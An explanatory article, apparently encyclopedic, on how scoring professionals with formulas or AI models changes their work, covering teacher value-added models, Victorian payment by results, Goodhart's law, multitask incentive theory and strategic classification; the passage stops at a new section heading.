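# Automated evaluation of professionals and how it changes the work being measured

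## What automated evaluation of professionals is

Automated evaluation of professionals is the practice of scoring a person's work with a formula, sensor or AI model, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Examples include a school district that rates teachers with a formula based on their students' test scores, a call center whose software grades every conversation, and a company that ranks its engineers by how often they use an AI tool. Employers attach consequences, which researchers call stakes, to the scores. These include changes in pay, promotion, dismissal and publication of the scores.

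Much of the evidence on such scoring comes from schools, especially American schools after 2009, when most states began to rate teachers partly on test results. Scoring by AI is newer, and researchers know less about it.

### What gets scored

Some systems score results. A school district looks at how much a teacher's students improved on a test, or a health department looks at how many of a surgeon's patients died, usually after adjusting for how sick they were. Students and patients care most about results, but results arrive late and the professional is only one of their causes.

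Other systems score recorded conduct, such as phone calls, video of a lesson or an operation, or keystrokes on a work computer. These scores describe how the person worked, regardless of the outcome. Most AI ratings are of this kind. An AI rating is a score that a machine-learning model, today usually a language model, gives to a person's work or recorded conduct. The model needs a transcript, video or document to score.

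In a few occupations, an instrument can check individual decisions. When a tennis line judge calls a ball out, a camera system shows within seconds where it landed, so an employer can count every mistake. Most professionals make decisions that are harder to check.

Finally, an employer can count activity, such as emails sent, lines of code written or queries put to an AI tool. Counting takes little effort because the software already logs this activity. A count is the least direct measure of quality, since an engineer who sends two hundred queries may have solved a hard problem or no problem at all.

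### Why professional work is hard to score

Managers can rarely check professional work the way a workshop manager measures a finished part, partly because people able to judge the work see little of it. A principal may sit in on two of a teacher's lessons a year, and usually only the patient hears what a doctor says in the consulting room.

The outcome also depends on other people. Tennessee has estimated teachers' effects on test scores since the 1990s. Potts (2013), in *Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System*, lists as a common complaint about the method that it is not always clear whose teaching produced a gain, because subjects overlap and teachers in some schools work in teams. A patient's survival likewise depends on the nurses, the anesthetist and the condition of the patient's heart.

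Professionals are also supposed to achieve several things. A teacher has to teach a class fractions, keep order, notice the child who has stopped eating lunch, and leave some of the students wanting to read. A test measures only whether they learned fractions. An employer who scores only what is easy to score has in effect chosen among these aims, often without meaning to.

### Human appraisal and the "Widget Effect"

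The older method is appraisal by a supervisor, who watches some of the work and fills in a form. In *The Widget Effect*, Weisberg, Sexton and colleagues (2009) studied this method in 12 school districts in Arkansas, Colorado, Illinois and Ohio, using rating records and surveys of about 15,000 teachers and 1,300 administrators. In districts with a two-point scale, more than 99 percent of tenured teachers were rated satisfactory. Ratings were only slightly more varied on longer scales. Chicago had four grades, and over five school years its evaluators gave the top one, "superior," 25,332 times and the bottom one 149 times. The title refers to the widget, economists' imaginary product, because Weisberg and colleagues argued that districts treated teachers as interchangeable.

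About 64 percent of tenured teachers had two or fewer observations before their latest rating, for an average of 75 minutes in all, and about three in four teachers were given nothing specific to improve. Yet in the four districts that the researchers surveyed more closely, 81 percent of administrators said that a tenured teacher in their school taught poorly, which the evaluation forms did not show. Administrators regarded dismissal as slow and uncertain, and teachers who had come to expect the top grade took anything lower as a personal attack.

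The New Teacher Project, which published the report, trains teachers and campaigns for changes in how districts manage them, so it had a position to advance. The ratings came from district files, and nobody has seriously disputed them. It is less certain what they prove, because a two-point scale records only whether a teacher is acceptable, and most teachers may well have been. Teachers surveyed in Akron and Chicago considered between 5 and 8 percent of their colleagues poor performers, which is many times the official figure of under 1 percent but still a small minority. The larger loss was probably information about everyone else, because the files did not distinguish excellent teachers from merely adequate ones.

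As a remedy, Weisberg and colleagues proposed stricter appraisal by trained evaluators, with several grades and real consequences. They called value-added models promising, but only as a supplement. (A value-added model is a statistical model that credits a teacher with the part of test-score growth that students' earlier scores and circumstances do not predict.) Such models covered only the minority of teachers whose students sat annual tests, and they were poor at separating teachers in the middle of the range. The report was still very influential. *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, published by the Shanker Institute, says it would be hard to find many recent advocacy publications that did more to shape education policy. The institute has ties to a national teachers' union, so it had no reason to flatter the report.

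### From school inspectors to language models

Paying teachers according to their pupils' results is much older than the computer. The British government was worried about costs after the Crimean War, and a royal commission had told it that elementary schools taught the basics badly. In 1862 it tied school grants to a yearly examination of individual children. *Payment by Results* (Rapple, 1994) reconstructs the scheme largely from the inspectors' annual reports. Besides a smaller sum for attendance, a school could claim eight shillings for each child over six who had attended more than 200 times. An inspector then examined the child in reading, writing and arithmetic, and the school lost two shillings and eightpence, a third of the money, for each subject failed. School managers often passed the risk on to teachers by paying them a small fixed salary plus all or a set share of the grant.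 Robert Lowe, the minister in charge, promised the public "a definite, clear, and precise test" of what it was paying for.

Grammar, geography and history earned no money at first, and teachers in many schools quickly cut back on them or dropped them. This is effort shifting, in which people move real effort from the unmeasured parts of a job to the measured ones. When an 1867 rule offered money for extra subjects, many teachers who had not made time for geography began to teach it.

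Teachers also gamed the examinations, raising scores in ways that did not improve the work. The reading examination had to use a book from the school, so teachers chose a short, easy one and drilled it for a year until most of the class knew it by heart. One inspector used to tell a fluent child to shut the book and carry on, and the child would proudly keep reciting. Teachers also copied down the inspectors' arithmetic questions and posted them to friends in schools that had not yet been visited.

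The scheme probably also improved accuracy in basic sums, and it led teachers to pay more attention to the youngest children and to slower children they had previously ignored, though not to those they expected to fail. Rapple judges the whole system harshly, but the inspectors he cites had no comparison group, so their reports are better evidence of what teachers did than of how much children gained or lost. The government dismantled the scheme in stages from 1890 and ended it in 1897.

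Tennessee replaced the inspector with a statistical model. A 1992 law required yearly estimates of each teacher's, school's and district's effect on students' progress, using a method developed by William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee. By 2013, Potts reports, the state sent test scores and class rosters at the start of June to the SAS Institute, the private company that owned the model, and had the estimates back by the middle of the month. Many teachers taught grades or subjects without a standardized test, and for about two-thirds of all teachers a significant part of the evaluation depended on the whole school's score.

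Federal law first influenced teacher evaluation indirectly. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 held schools accountable for test results, with a target of 100 percent proficiency by 2014. It required teachers to have credentials, generally a degree, a state certificate and proof that they knew their subject. In 2009, during a recession, Race to the Top offered states $4.35 billion in competitive grants. The rules, set out in the U.S. Department of Education's *Race to the Top Program Executive Summary* (2009), allotted 58 of 500 points to plans for improving teachers and principals through performance evaluation. Student growth had to be "a significant factor" in the ratings, and the ratings had to inform decisions on pay, tenure and removal. States whose laws barred them from linking student scores to individual teachers could not compete.

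From 2011 the department also offered states waivers from No Child Left Behind if they built evaluation systems of this kind. According to the Alliance for Excellent Education (2016), an advocacy group, the waivers required states to evaluate teachers, while the federal laws before and after them did not. The National Council on Teacher Quality, a group that favors more rigorous evaluation, counted 15 states that linked teacher reviews to student scores in 2009, and 42 states and the District of Columbia in 2015 (Education Week, 2015).

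Congress dropped the requirement in December 2015, when it passed the Every Student Succeeds Act. By then, the use of test scores had provoked more than a dozen lawsuits and helped fuel a movement of parents who kept their children out of the tests, according to *ESSA Loosens Reins on Teacher Evaluations, Qualifications* (Sawchuk, 2016). The U.S. Code now provides that nothing in that part of the law authorizes federal officials to "mandate, direct, or control" a teacher evaluation system. Some state requirements remained, though. According to a more recent count on NCTQ's *Teacher Evaluation* page, 21 states and the District of Columbia do not require student growth in evaluations, which leaves 29 states that do.

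Call centers had long recorded conversations, but supervisors had time to listen to only a few per agent. Speech-recognition software, which spread through the industry in the 2000s and 2010s, let firms transcribe calls in bulk and search them for required phrases, long silences or raised voices. These searches could establish that an agent had read out the legal notice, but not that the agent had solved the customer's problem.

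Language models loosened that limit. From 2023, when models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 became widely available, an employer could write its criteria in ordinary English and have a model grade a transcript, a report or a piece of code against them, though not necessarily accurately. Tennessee could not score most of its teachers individually because no test covered what they taught, but a language model can grade any work that leaves a written record, as most professional work now does.

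### Terms for reading the evidence

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if someone measured the same person again. Payment by results was not very reliable, since some inspectors failed children whom a colleague in the next district would have passed. Validity is how far a score reflects the quality its users want to measure. Matthew Arnold, the poet and school inspector, complained in the 1860s that clever preparation could get children through the reading examination without their really being able to read. A score can be reliable but invalid, as when a child who has memorized the book passes the reading examination every time.

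The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Test scores usually form a bell curve, in which about two-thirds of students lie within one standard deviation of the middle. Researchers report effects in this unit so they can compare results across different tests. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

A natural experiment estimates the effect of a change that reached some people or places and not others, or reached them at different times. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study new teacher evaluation systems, which 44 American states introduced in different years between 2009 and 2017. The researchers compared the change in test scores in states that had already started with the change over the same period in states that had not. Their average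 estimate was close to zero, and precise enough to rule out a gain in mathematics of even 0.015 standard deviations, less than one percentile for the middle student. The comparison assumes that scores in early and late states would otherwise have moved in parallel, so the researchers checked whether other education reforms of those years could account for the result.

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets the treatment, for instance which teachers can earn a bonus for higher scores. The two groups then differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the treatment. These trials give the clearest evidence of cause, but they are often short, and people may behave differently in a one-year trial than under a rule they expect to last their whole careers.

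English inspectors were already asking in the 1860s how scoring work changes it, and these tools raise the same question. If an employer starts scoring its staff and the scores go up, people may be doing the job better. They may also have shifted their effort toward whatever is scored, or found a way to raise the score without improving the work. Or weak performers may have left. According to Bleiberg and colleagues, reformers expected evaluation to help schools in two ways: weak teachers would leave, and those who stayed would do better work. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone, so they usually need another measure of the same work, one that carries no stakes.

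## Why scoring work changes it: the theory

In 1975 Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published an essay called *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of its examples was universities, which hope professors will take teaching seriously but promote them mostly for research. Professors who neglect their lectures are responding sensibly to the promotion rules. Kerr advised managers to find out what their organizations actually rewarded.

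Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed something similar about money in the same year. Central banks had begun trying to hold down inflation by controlling the amount of money in circulation. Of the several ways to measure that amount, each bank picked the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In Goodhart's own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the failures seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it for control. He meant this as a throwaway joke, and based it on a few observations rather than a theory.

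The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. A score under pressure may well keep part of its value. Goodhart also noted that officials who set a target like to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they are supposed to be checking. A manager who has just bought a scoring system has a similar incentive to overlook it.

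Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, argued in 1976 that pressure on a statistic distorts both the statistic and the activity it measures. His best example is the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. Some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved them, which falsified only the number. But a burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed, so the pursuit of clearances was also affecting sentencing. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He still thought achievement tests could be good indicators where teachers were aiming at general competence, and he advised researchers to evaluate policies rather than individual people.

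### Jobs with several tasks

Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell explained how things tend to go wrong, but not how an employer could work out whether the damage would outweigh the benefit. Economists approached that question through the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) wants another (the agent) to do work but cannot see how much effort the agent makes. The early models usually gave the agent a single task, so the only serious drawback of paying for results was that it exposed the agent to bad luck. On that reasoning, most firms should use far more performance pay than they do.

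Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an agent who has several tasks. Its opening example is the American debate over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters said that teachers would work harder. Opponents said that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to focus on the basic skills tested. Both sides can be right in the model, as a simplified version shows.

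Suppose a teacher divides effort between tested work, e₁, and untested work, e₂, and chooses the amounts that make this expression as large as possible:

(m + w)e₁ + m·e₂ − (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − t·e₁·e₂

Here m is what the teacher gets out of each unit of work without any bonus, such as pride or concern for the children, and w is the extra pay for each unit of tested effort. The squared terms represent fatigue, which rises faster the more the teacher does. When t is positive, the last term makes the two kinds of work compete, so an hour spent on one makes an hour for the other harder to find.

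The teacher adds effort of each kind until the burden of the next unit equals its benefit, which happens when m + w = e₁ + t·e₂ and m = e₂ + t·e₁. The results below use m = 1 and t = 0.5.

| Score pay (w) | Tested effort | Untested effort | Value to students if untested effort counts the same | If it counts double | If it counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
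| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The bonus raises the teacher's total effort from 1.33 to 2 and triples tested effort. But each extra unit of tested effort reduces untested effort by half a unit (in general, t units), so the bonus helps students only if a unit of untested effort is worth less than twice as much to them as a unit of tested effort (in general, less than 1/t times as much). If it is worth three times as much, students get a quarter less than they did before the bonus, even though test scores look excellent.

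So people who agree about how teachers behave can still disagree about the bonus, because they put different weights on what the test leaves out. They may also disagree about t. Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed t to be negative, which would mean that teaching the basics makes it easier to teach everything else. If t is −0.5, raising w from 0 to 1 lifts tested effort from 2 to 3.33 and untested effort from 2 to 2.67. A negative t is plausible for early reading, since a child who cannot read is hard to teach anything else, but much less plausible for rehearsing the format of a multiple-choice test.

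In the small model, the teacher has no untested effort left to give up once w passes 1. Raising pay further then produces more tested work, and the value to students starts rising again. The model therefore oddly implies that enough drilling could replace the rest of an education. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered the opposite case, in which a homeowner hires a builder and a job done with no care is worthless. The homeowner can easily see whether the job finished on time but cannot measure courtesy or care. If the builder can move attention freely between punctuality and care, any bonus for punctuality draws all of it away from care. At a fixed price the builder will divide the time as the homeowner asks, so the best bonus is zero, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

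That conclusion depends on the builder being willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus, and it fits some otherwise puzzling facts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to McDonald's and Burger King, which own about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchise the rest. A franchisee keeps at least 90 percent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant next door typically gets no explicit bonus. The franchisee owns the business and bears the loss if it runs down, whereas a manager with a sales bonus could let the restaurant decay and move on.

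Another remedy is to redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one person's job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another's, then use strong incentives only for the first person. A school could in principle have one teacher for basic skills and another for the rest. This works only where the tasks can be separated, and much professional work is hard to divide this way.

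### Noise and distortion

A score can go wrong in two separate ways. Noise is a lack of reliability, as when three of a teacher's best students have flu on the day of the test. Distortion means that the actions that raise the score differ from those that improve the work.

George Baker, an American economist, centered a 1992 model on distortion. Suppose that nobody yet pays teachers for scores, and that the best teachers' students happen to score highest. The scores would then identify good teachers quite well. Once a district pays for scores, however, their value as an incentive depends on whether the next hour a teacher spends raising them also improves the teaching, which the earlier correlation does not show. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker described any performance measure by its distortion and its noise, which he called "risk" because the worker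 bears it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus keeps the two apart. Adapted to the teacher above, with v for the weight on untested effort, r for how much the teacher dislikes risk and s for the amount of noise (its variance), it is:

w = (1 − t·v) / (1 + r·s·(1 − t²))

Noise appears only in the denominator of the bonus formula, so more noise makes the best bonus smaller. If untested effort counts the same as tested effort, the best bonus is 0.5 with a perfectly accurate test and 0.29 when r times s equals 1. Distortion appears in the numerator. If untested effort counts three times as much as tested effort, the numerator is −0.5, and no improvement in the test's accuracy can make a bonus worth paying.

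This is why more data reduces only noise. Averaging over four times as many students halves the error due to chance, but more answers to the same kind of question provide no further information about whether the students have become curious. Data about the neglected part of the job would help, because it would be a new measure. Similarly, call center software that grades every call removes the chance error that arises when a supervisor hears only some of them, but if the criteria are badly chosen, the agent's score is a precise measure of the wrong thing. Greater precision can even make matters worse, because an employer who trusts a score is more likely to base pay or dismissal on it.

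### What people do about a score

A person whose employer starts scoring them can respond in several ways, and may well combine them:

- They can work harder at the job as a whole, which is what the employer wants.
- They can shift effort toward whatever the score covers, as the teacher in the example does.
- They can game the score. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite law schools that created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their published employment rates. Ederer and colleagues use "gaming" more widely, to cover effort shifting and also the timing of decisions to catch a temporarily high reward.
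- They can choose easier cases. Campbell described employment offices that rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.
- They can leave. If weak performers go, the average improves, but a strong performer who dislikes the system often finds it easiest to get another job.

The shape of the reward also matters. The teacher in the example earns the same for each unit of tested effort, so she always has a reason to do a little more. With a pass mark, the gain from extra effort depends on how close someone is to the mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and luck moves scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. For someone whose work deserves exactly 60, one point of real improvement raises the chance of passing by about 4 percentage points. For someone at 40 or 80, it adds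 only about half a percentage point. Effort therefore goes where it most improves the chance of passing, which for a school judged on pass rates means the students just below the line. Workers who can count their own progress exactly tend to stop once they are over the line. When a Chinese medical-device company demanded 200 AI queries a month, 95 percent of users submitted 220 or fewer, according to *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

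### When pay or monitoring weakens motivation

So far m, the teacher's own reason for doing the work, has stayed fixed while the bonus changed. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey questioned that assumption in 1993. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) summarizes his proposal that monitoring can lower effort by reducing intrinsic motivation, contrary to what principal-agent theory predicts. Economists call this loss of motivation crowding out. For example, a nurse who stays late out of concern for a patient may stop when a system starts logging the extra minutes, because she takes the logging as a sign that the hospital does not trust her.

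In the example, total effort is (2m + w)/1.5, so a bonus of w = 0.5 lowers total effort if it reduces the teacher's own motivation, m, by more than a quarter. If m falls from 1 to 0.6, tested effort still rises from 0.67 to 1.07, but untested effort falls from 0.67 to 0.07 and total effort from 1.33 to 1.13. The employer would see scores clearly improve even though the teacher was doing less work overall.

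There is also evidence for the ordinary view. *When an AI Judges Your Work* cites a field experiment in call centers by Nagin and others (2002), whose results were consistent with "rational cheaters," workers who respond strategically to how closely the employer is watching. Most large organizations probably have both kinds of people, and a system strict enough to catch the cheaters could discourage the others.

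### Strategic classification

Computer scientists approached the problem through cases such as bank lending. A bank trains a model on past borrowers and uses it to decide on loans, and applicants learn what the model looks for and change those things. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, treated this as a game between two players. One player publishes a rule for sorting people. The other sees the rule and changes the features the rule uses if the better result is worth the effort. The aim was to find a rule that still sorted people accurately after they had all adjusted.

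Early work of this kind counted every adjustment as manipulation and assumed that the person's real quality never changed. For an employer, that leaves out the most interesting possibility, that staff get better. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan considered it in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), where a person chooses among kinds of effort and the evaluator wants some kinds more than others. They showed that if the person can always raise their score more by switching from the wanted effort to another kind, no scoring rule will produce the wanted effort. For example, if padding a report gains an analyst more marks than checking its facts under every weighting of the graded features, the analyst will pad it.

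That case becomes more common when text is easy to generate. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models contests in which people divide their effort between creative work, which the organizer values, and mechanical work, which AI has made easy and which inflates the result. They put too much effort into the mechanical work. The paper applies the idea to code from Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions. The contest is a harsher setting than the teacher's because only the creative work benefits the organizer.

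In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. They imagine a company that screens software engineers by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing more will become better engineers if writing open-source code improves their skills, but not if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. The records of past applicants could look the same in both cases. They define the improvement a rule produces as people's average quality after they respond to it minus their average quality before, and they call a rule that produces no improvement an incentive to game.

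Miller and colleagues' main result is a proof that finding a rule that makes people improve is at least as hard as finding out what causes quality, because anyone with a dependable method for designing such rules could use it to discover the causes. An employer therefore cannot get a good incentive just by fitting a model to the files of its best past employees. It needs to know what made them good, and intuition is an unreliable guide. For example, rewarding punctuality sounds as if it should raise productivity, but a study that Miller and colleagues cite suggests otherwise.

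The same paper notes that a score based entirely on a symptom of quality can still bring improvement if improving the cause is an easy way to improve the symptom. For example, if a test is varied enough that drilling barely helps, the easiest way to raise scores may be to teach well.

More recent work addresses some gaps in the early models. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who do not fully understand the rule and work only until they are reasonably likely to pass. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) compares decision-makers who do and don't plan for people's reactions. In its simulations, a firm that equalizes acceptance rates between groups without considering reactions can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve, while a firm that plans ahead can meet the same standard and preserve that incentive.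 *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) covers rules that cause both gaming and real improvement, which is probably the normal case at work. Its experiments use synthetic and partly synthetic data. This kind of research is useful for finding rules that would fail even if everyone behaved predictably, but much less so for understanding how real employees behave.

One defense against gaming is to keep the scoring rule secret. Credit-scoring companies have long used the risk of gaming as a reason for secrecy, and in 1830 Jeremy Bentham made a similar argument about civil service examinations, that candidates who cannot guess the questions have to study everything. Ederer and colleagues worked out when secrecy helps the employer, using a model in which each worker finds one of two tasks easier and only the worker knows which. If the employer publishes the weights,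 at least some workers neglect one of the tasks. If the employer commits to choosing at random which task will count for more, cautious workers spread their effort to protect themselves.

Uncertainty about the scheme also makes workers carry more risk, and the employer has to pay them for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better when the employer already knows which task each worker prefers, when workers are not cautious enough for the uncertainty to make them do both tasks, or when balance between the tasks matters little. Their model covers pay but not appeals, and a professional who does not know how the score works will find it hard to challenge a mistake in it.

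### Work without a score

Leaving professionals alone is not always better. The bonus in the worked example does harm because it reduces effort the teacher was already making without it, and not every teacher makes much. Suppose the teacher's motivation is 0.25 instead of 1, and untested effort still has triple weight. Without a bonus, the teacher does 0.17 of each kind of work, worth 0.67 to students. With a bonus of 0.5, the teacher gives up untested work completely and does 0.75 of the tested kind, worth 0.75. The bonus that harmed the committed teacher's students slightly helps this one's, because this teacher was doing little untested work to begin with. Unmeasured work suffers from ordinary neglect too, and the neglect can last for years when official ratings hide it, as they did in the districts that Weisberg and colleagues studied.

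Removing the formula does not remove the incentive problem either, because somebody still decides who gets the promotion. A supervisor can have favorites, and staff who know it can spend their time being liked, volunteering for visible projects and keeping bad news quiet. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention work by Milgrom and by Milgrom and Roberts on how employees divide their time between office politics and production. This is also effort shifting, with the supervisor's opinion as the measure. A test score, at least, does not depend on whether the principal likes the teacher.

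*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) found that formulas and human judgment can also support each other. No court will enforce a bonus that depends on a manager's opinion, so a firm pays it only to keep the employee's trust. A more accurate objective measure can make the whole relationship more valuable, which gives the firm less reason to cheat and lets it put more weight on judgment. But if the measure is good enough for the firm to manage without the employee's trust, the employee can no longer believe the firm's promises about everything else.

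## Value-added models: how well a test-score formula measures a teacher

Economists who model incentives usually take the performance measure as given, but a school district has to build one from only test scores and class lists. A value-added model uses these to calculate a number for each teacher. Researchers have tested these models thoroughly, partly because school records cover millions of children over decades. They mostly agree that luck accounts for a large part of a teacher's score in a single year, but agree less about how much the score depends on which students the principal put in the class.

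### The formula

A common version of the model is:

A(i,t) = b·A(i,t−1) + g·X(i,t) + v(j) + e(i,t)

A(i,t) is student i's test score at the end of year t, in standard deviations above or below the grade average, and A(i,t−1) is the student's score a year earlier. X(i,t) stands for recorded circumstances such as poverty, a disability or limited English. The weights b and g show how strongly last year's score and those circumstances predict this year's score. v(j) is the effect of teacher j, and e(i,t) is everything else that affects the score, such as a headache or a lucky guess.

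An analyst estimates b and g from the whole district's records and uses them to predict each student's score. Suppose b is 0.7 and a girl scored 0.5 last year. If we ignore her circumstances, her predicted score is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If she scores 0.45, she is 0.10 above the prediction. The teacher's raw value-added score is the average of these differences across the class.

A value-added score compares a teacher with the average teacher, whose effect analysts set at zero. If every teacher in the district improved by the same amount, nobody's score would change, and roughly half would still be below average.

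### What Tennessee and New York did differently

The model that William Sanders designed for Tennessee has no b and no X. It treats a student's record as a stack of layers:

Grade 3 score = average + T₃ + e₃

Grade 4 score = average + T₃ + T₄ + e₄

Grade 5 score = average + T₃ + T₄ + T₅ + e₅

T₃ is the effect of the third-grade teacher, T₄ that of the fourth-grade teacher, and so on. The software analyzes each student's scores from several years and subjects together. A child whose home life holds back her scores usually scores low every year, so the model uses her score history in place of data about her family. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines fixed quantities (the averages) with teacher effects that it treats as random draws from a bell curve.

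The layered model carries a third-grade teacher's effect forward at full strength, but real effects seem to fade. The economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger found in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (2008) that teachers' effects in Los Angeles faded by about 50 percent a year. Suppose a third-grade teacher lifts a class by 0.15 and half of that fades within a year. The model still expects the full 0.15, so a fourth-grade teacher who inherits the whole class will look about 0.075 worse than she is. The error is smaller when her students come from several classes.

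New York State used student growth percentiles, which compare each student with others who had similar past scores. A student with a growth percentile of 70 did better than 70 percent of those students. A teacher's score was the average percentile of the class, with adjustments for some student circumstances. This score describes how the class did, and its calculation includes no term for the teacher, but a state that uses it in a teacher's evaluation is treating it as the teacher's effect.

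### How much is luck

An invented example shows how much one year of test scores can reveal about a teacher. Suppose that teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that each class has 25 students, whose scores differ from their predicted scores with a standard deviation of 0.6. Chance events that affect the whole class, such as a disruptive student or a dog barking outside on test day, add variation from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.08.

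These numbers are realistic. The economists Hanushek and Rivkin (2010) collected estimates of the spread of teacher effects in mathematics, which range from 0.11 in Texas and New York City to 0.26 in an unnamed city. The estimate for North Carolina is 0.15.

Luck in a class average has a variance of 0.6²/25 + 0.08², or 0.0208, which gives a standard error of 0.144. That is almost as large as the spread of true teacher effects. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between teachers:

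reliability = 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.0208) = 0.52

Averaging over three years divides the variance due to luck by three and raises reliability to 0.76. Larger classes help only up to a point, because they don't reduce the luck that students share. Even with a thousand students in a single year, reliability would not reach 0.8.

An exactly average teacher has about a one in three chance of ranking in roughly the top or bottom quarter in any year. The raw score is therefore a poor guess at a teacher's true effect, so analysts multiply it by its reliability, a correction called shrinkage. After one year, a raw score of +0.20 becomes about 0.10, because a score that far above average probably includes some good luck. An average of +0.20 over three years becomes 0.15.

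Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate across all teachers, but it tends to pull the estimates of unusual teachers with little data too close to the average. With ten students instead of 25, a raw estimate of +0.20 shrinks to +0.07, however good the teacher is.

Real scores may be noisier than the example. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) found a reliability of 0.43 in elementary school mathematics when they used one year's class to predict the next, and 0.25 when they used it to predict a class seven years later. Part of a teacher's effect seems to be permanent, and part changes over the years. Chetty and colleagues therefore gave recent classes more weight than old ones, while most models weight them equally.

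### Who gets flagged

Some districts have used the standard error to decide which scores are low enough to act on. Houston, for example, sorted teachers by their score divided by its standard error. Suppose a district in the invented example flags every teacher whose raw score is more than two standard errors below zero.

| | One year of data | Three years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.144 | 0.083 |
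| Exactly average teachers flagged | 2% | 2% |
| Teachers one standard deviation below average flagged | 17% | 42% |
| Teachers two standard deviations below average missed | 47% | 5% |
| All teachers flagged | 8% | 17% |

With one year of data, the rule rarely flags average teachers, but it misses almost half of the very weak ones. About one in 28 of the teachers it flags is actually above average. About a third are less than one standard deviation below average, which makes them ordinary teachers who had a bad year.

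In the last row, the rule uses three years of data and flags twice as many teachers, although nobody's teaching has changed. The extra data shrink the standard error, so a smaller shortfall counts as two standard errors. The rule picks out teachers whom the district can confidently call below average, who are not necessarily bad teachers. A teacher with large classes can be flagged for a shortfall for which a colleague with small classes would not be.

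Growth percentiles are similarly noisy. In the example, a teacher one standard deviation above average would have an average growth percentile of about 57, while chance differences among 25 students move a class average by nearly six points. Sheri Lederman, a teacher in New York, scored 14 out of 20 one year and 1 the next.

Noise can make value-added models show teacher effects that do not exist. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (2019), Marianne Bitler, Sean Corcoran, Thurston Domina and Emily Penner applied common value-added models to the heights of New York City students. The spread of teachers' apparent effects on height was nearly as large as the spread of their effects on mathematics and reading, although teachers do not affect height. The researchers traced most of the spread in height effects to noise and little of it to how schools assign students.

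The invented example gives much the same result. If every teacher's true effect were zero, raw scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.144, so a wide spread of scores is no evidence that teachers differ. To show that they do, researchers must find that the same teachers score high or low again with different students. Test-score effects repeat in this way, but imperfectly, with a reliability of 0.43.

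### Does the formula measure the teacher or the class?

Averaging a teacher's scores over several years evens out luck, but not the effect of a consistent pattern in class assignments. If a principal sends the most restless children to the same patient teacher every year, and the formula includes no measure of restlessness, her score will be low every year.

Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, tested whether value-added models properly account for how schools assign students to teachers. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), he used three common models to estimate fifth-grade teachers' "effects" on their students' fourth-grade gains in North Carolina. Teachers cannot affect what children learned before they met, so the estimated effects would have been close to zero if the models had handled student assignment properly. They were large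 in all three models.

Schools were evidently grouping students by how the previous year had gone. This violates an assumption of the models but does not show how wrong the scores are. If last year's test score captures most of what principals and parents consider when placing students, the formula removes most of the resulting bias.

Kane and Staiger tested value-added estimates in Los Angeles by having classrooms assigned to teachers at random. They first estimated teachers' effects from ordinary past records, then checked whether those estimates predicted the new results. They reported that estimates controlling for students' earlier scores gave unbiased predictions, and that adding the average characteristics of the class made the predictions more accurate.

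The Measures of Effective Teaching project ran a larger random-assignment experiment, reported in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* in 2013. Its researchers rated teachers on a combination of test-score records, classroom observations and student surveys. Teachers with higher ratings raised achievement more when they were randomly assigned classes, by about as much as the researchers had predicted. This is good evidence for the combined measure, but weaker evidence for a test-score formula used alone. Both experiments randomized classes only within schools, so they provide little evidence about comparisons between a teacher in a rich suburb and one in a poor city neighborhood.

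### Following teachers who move

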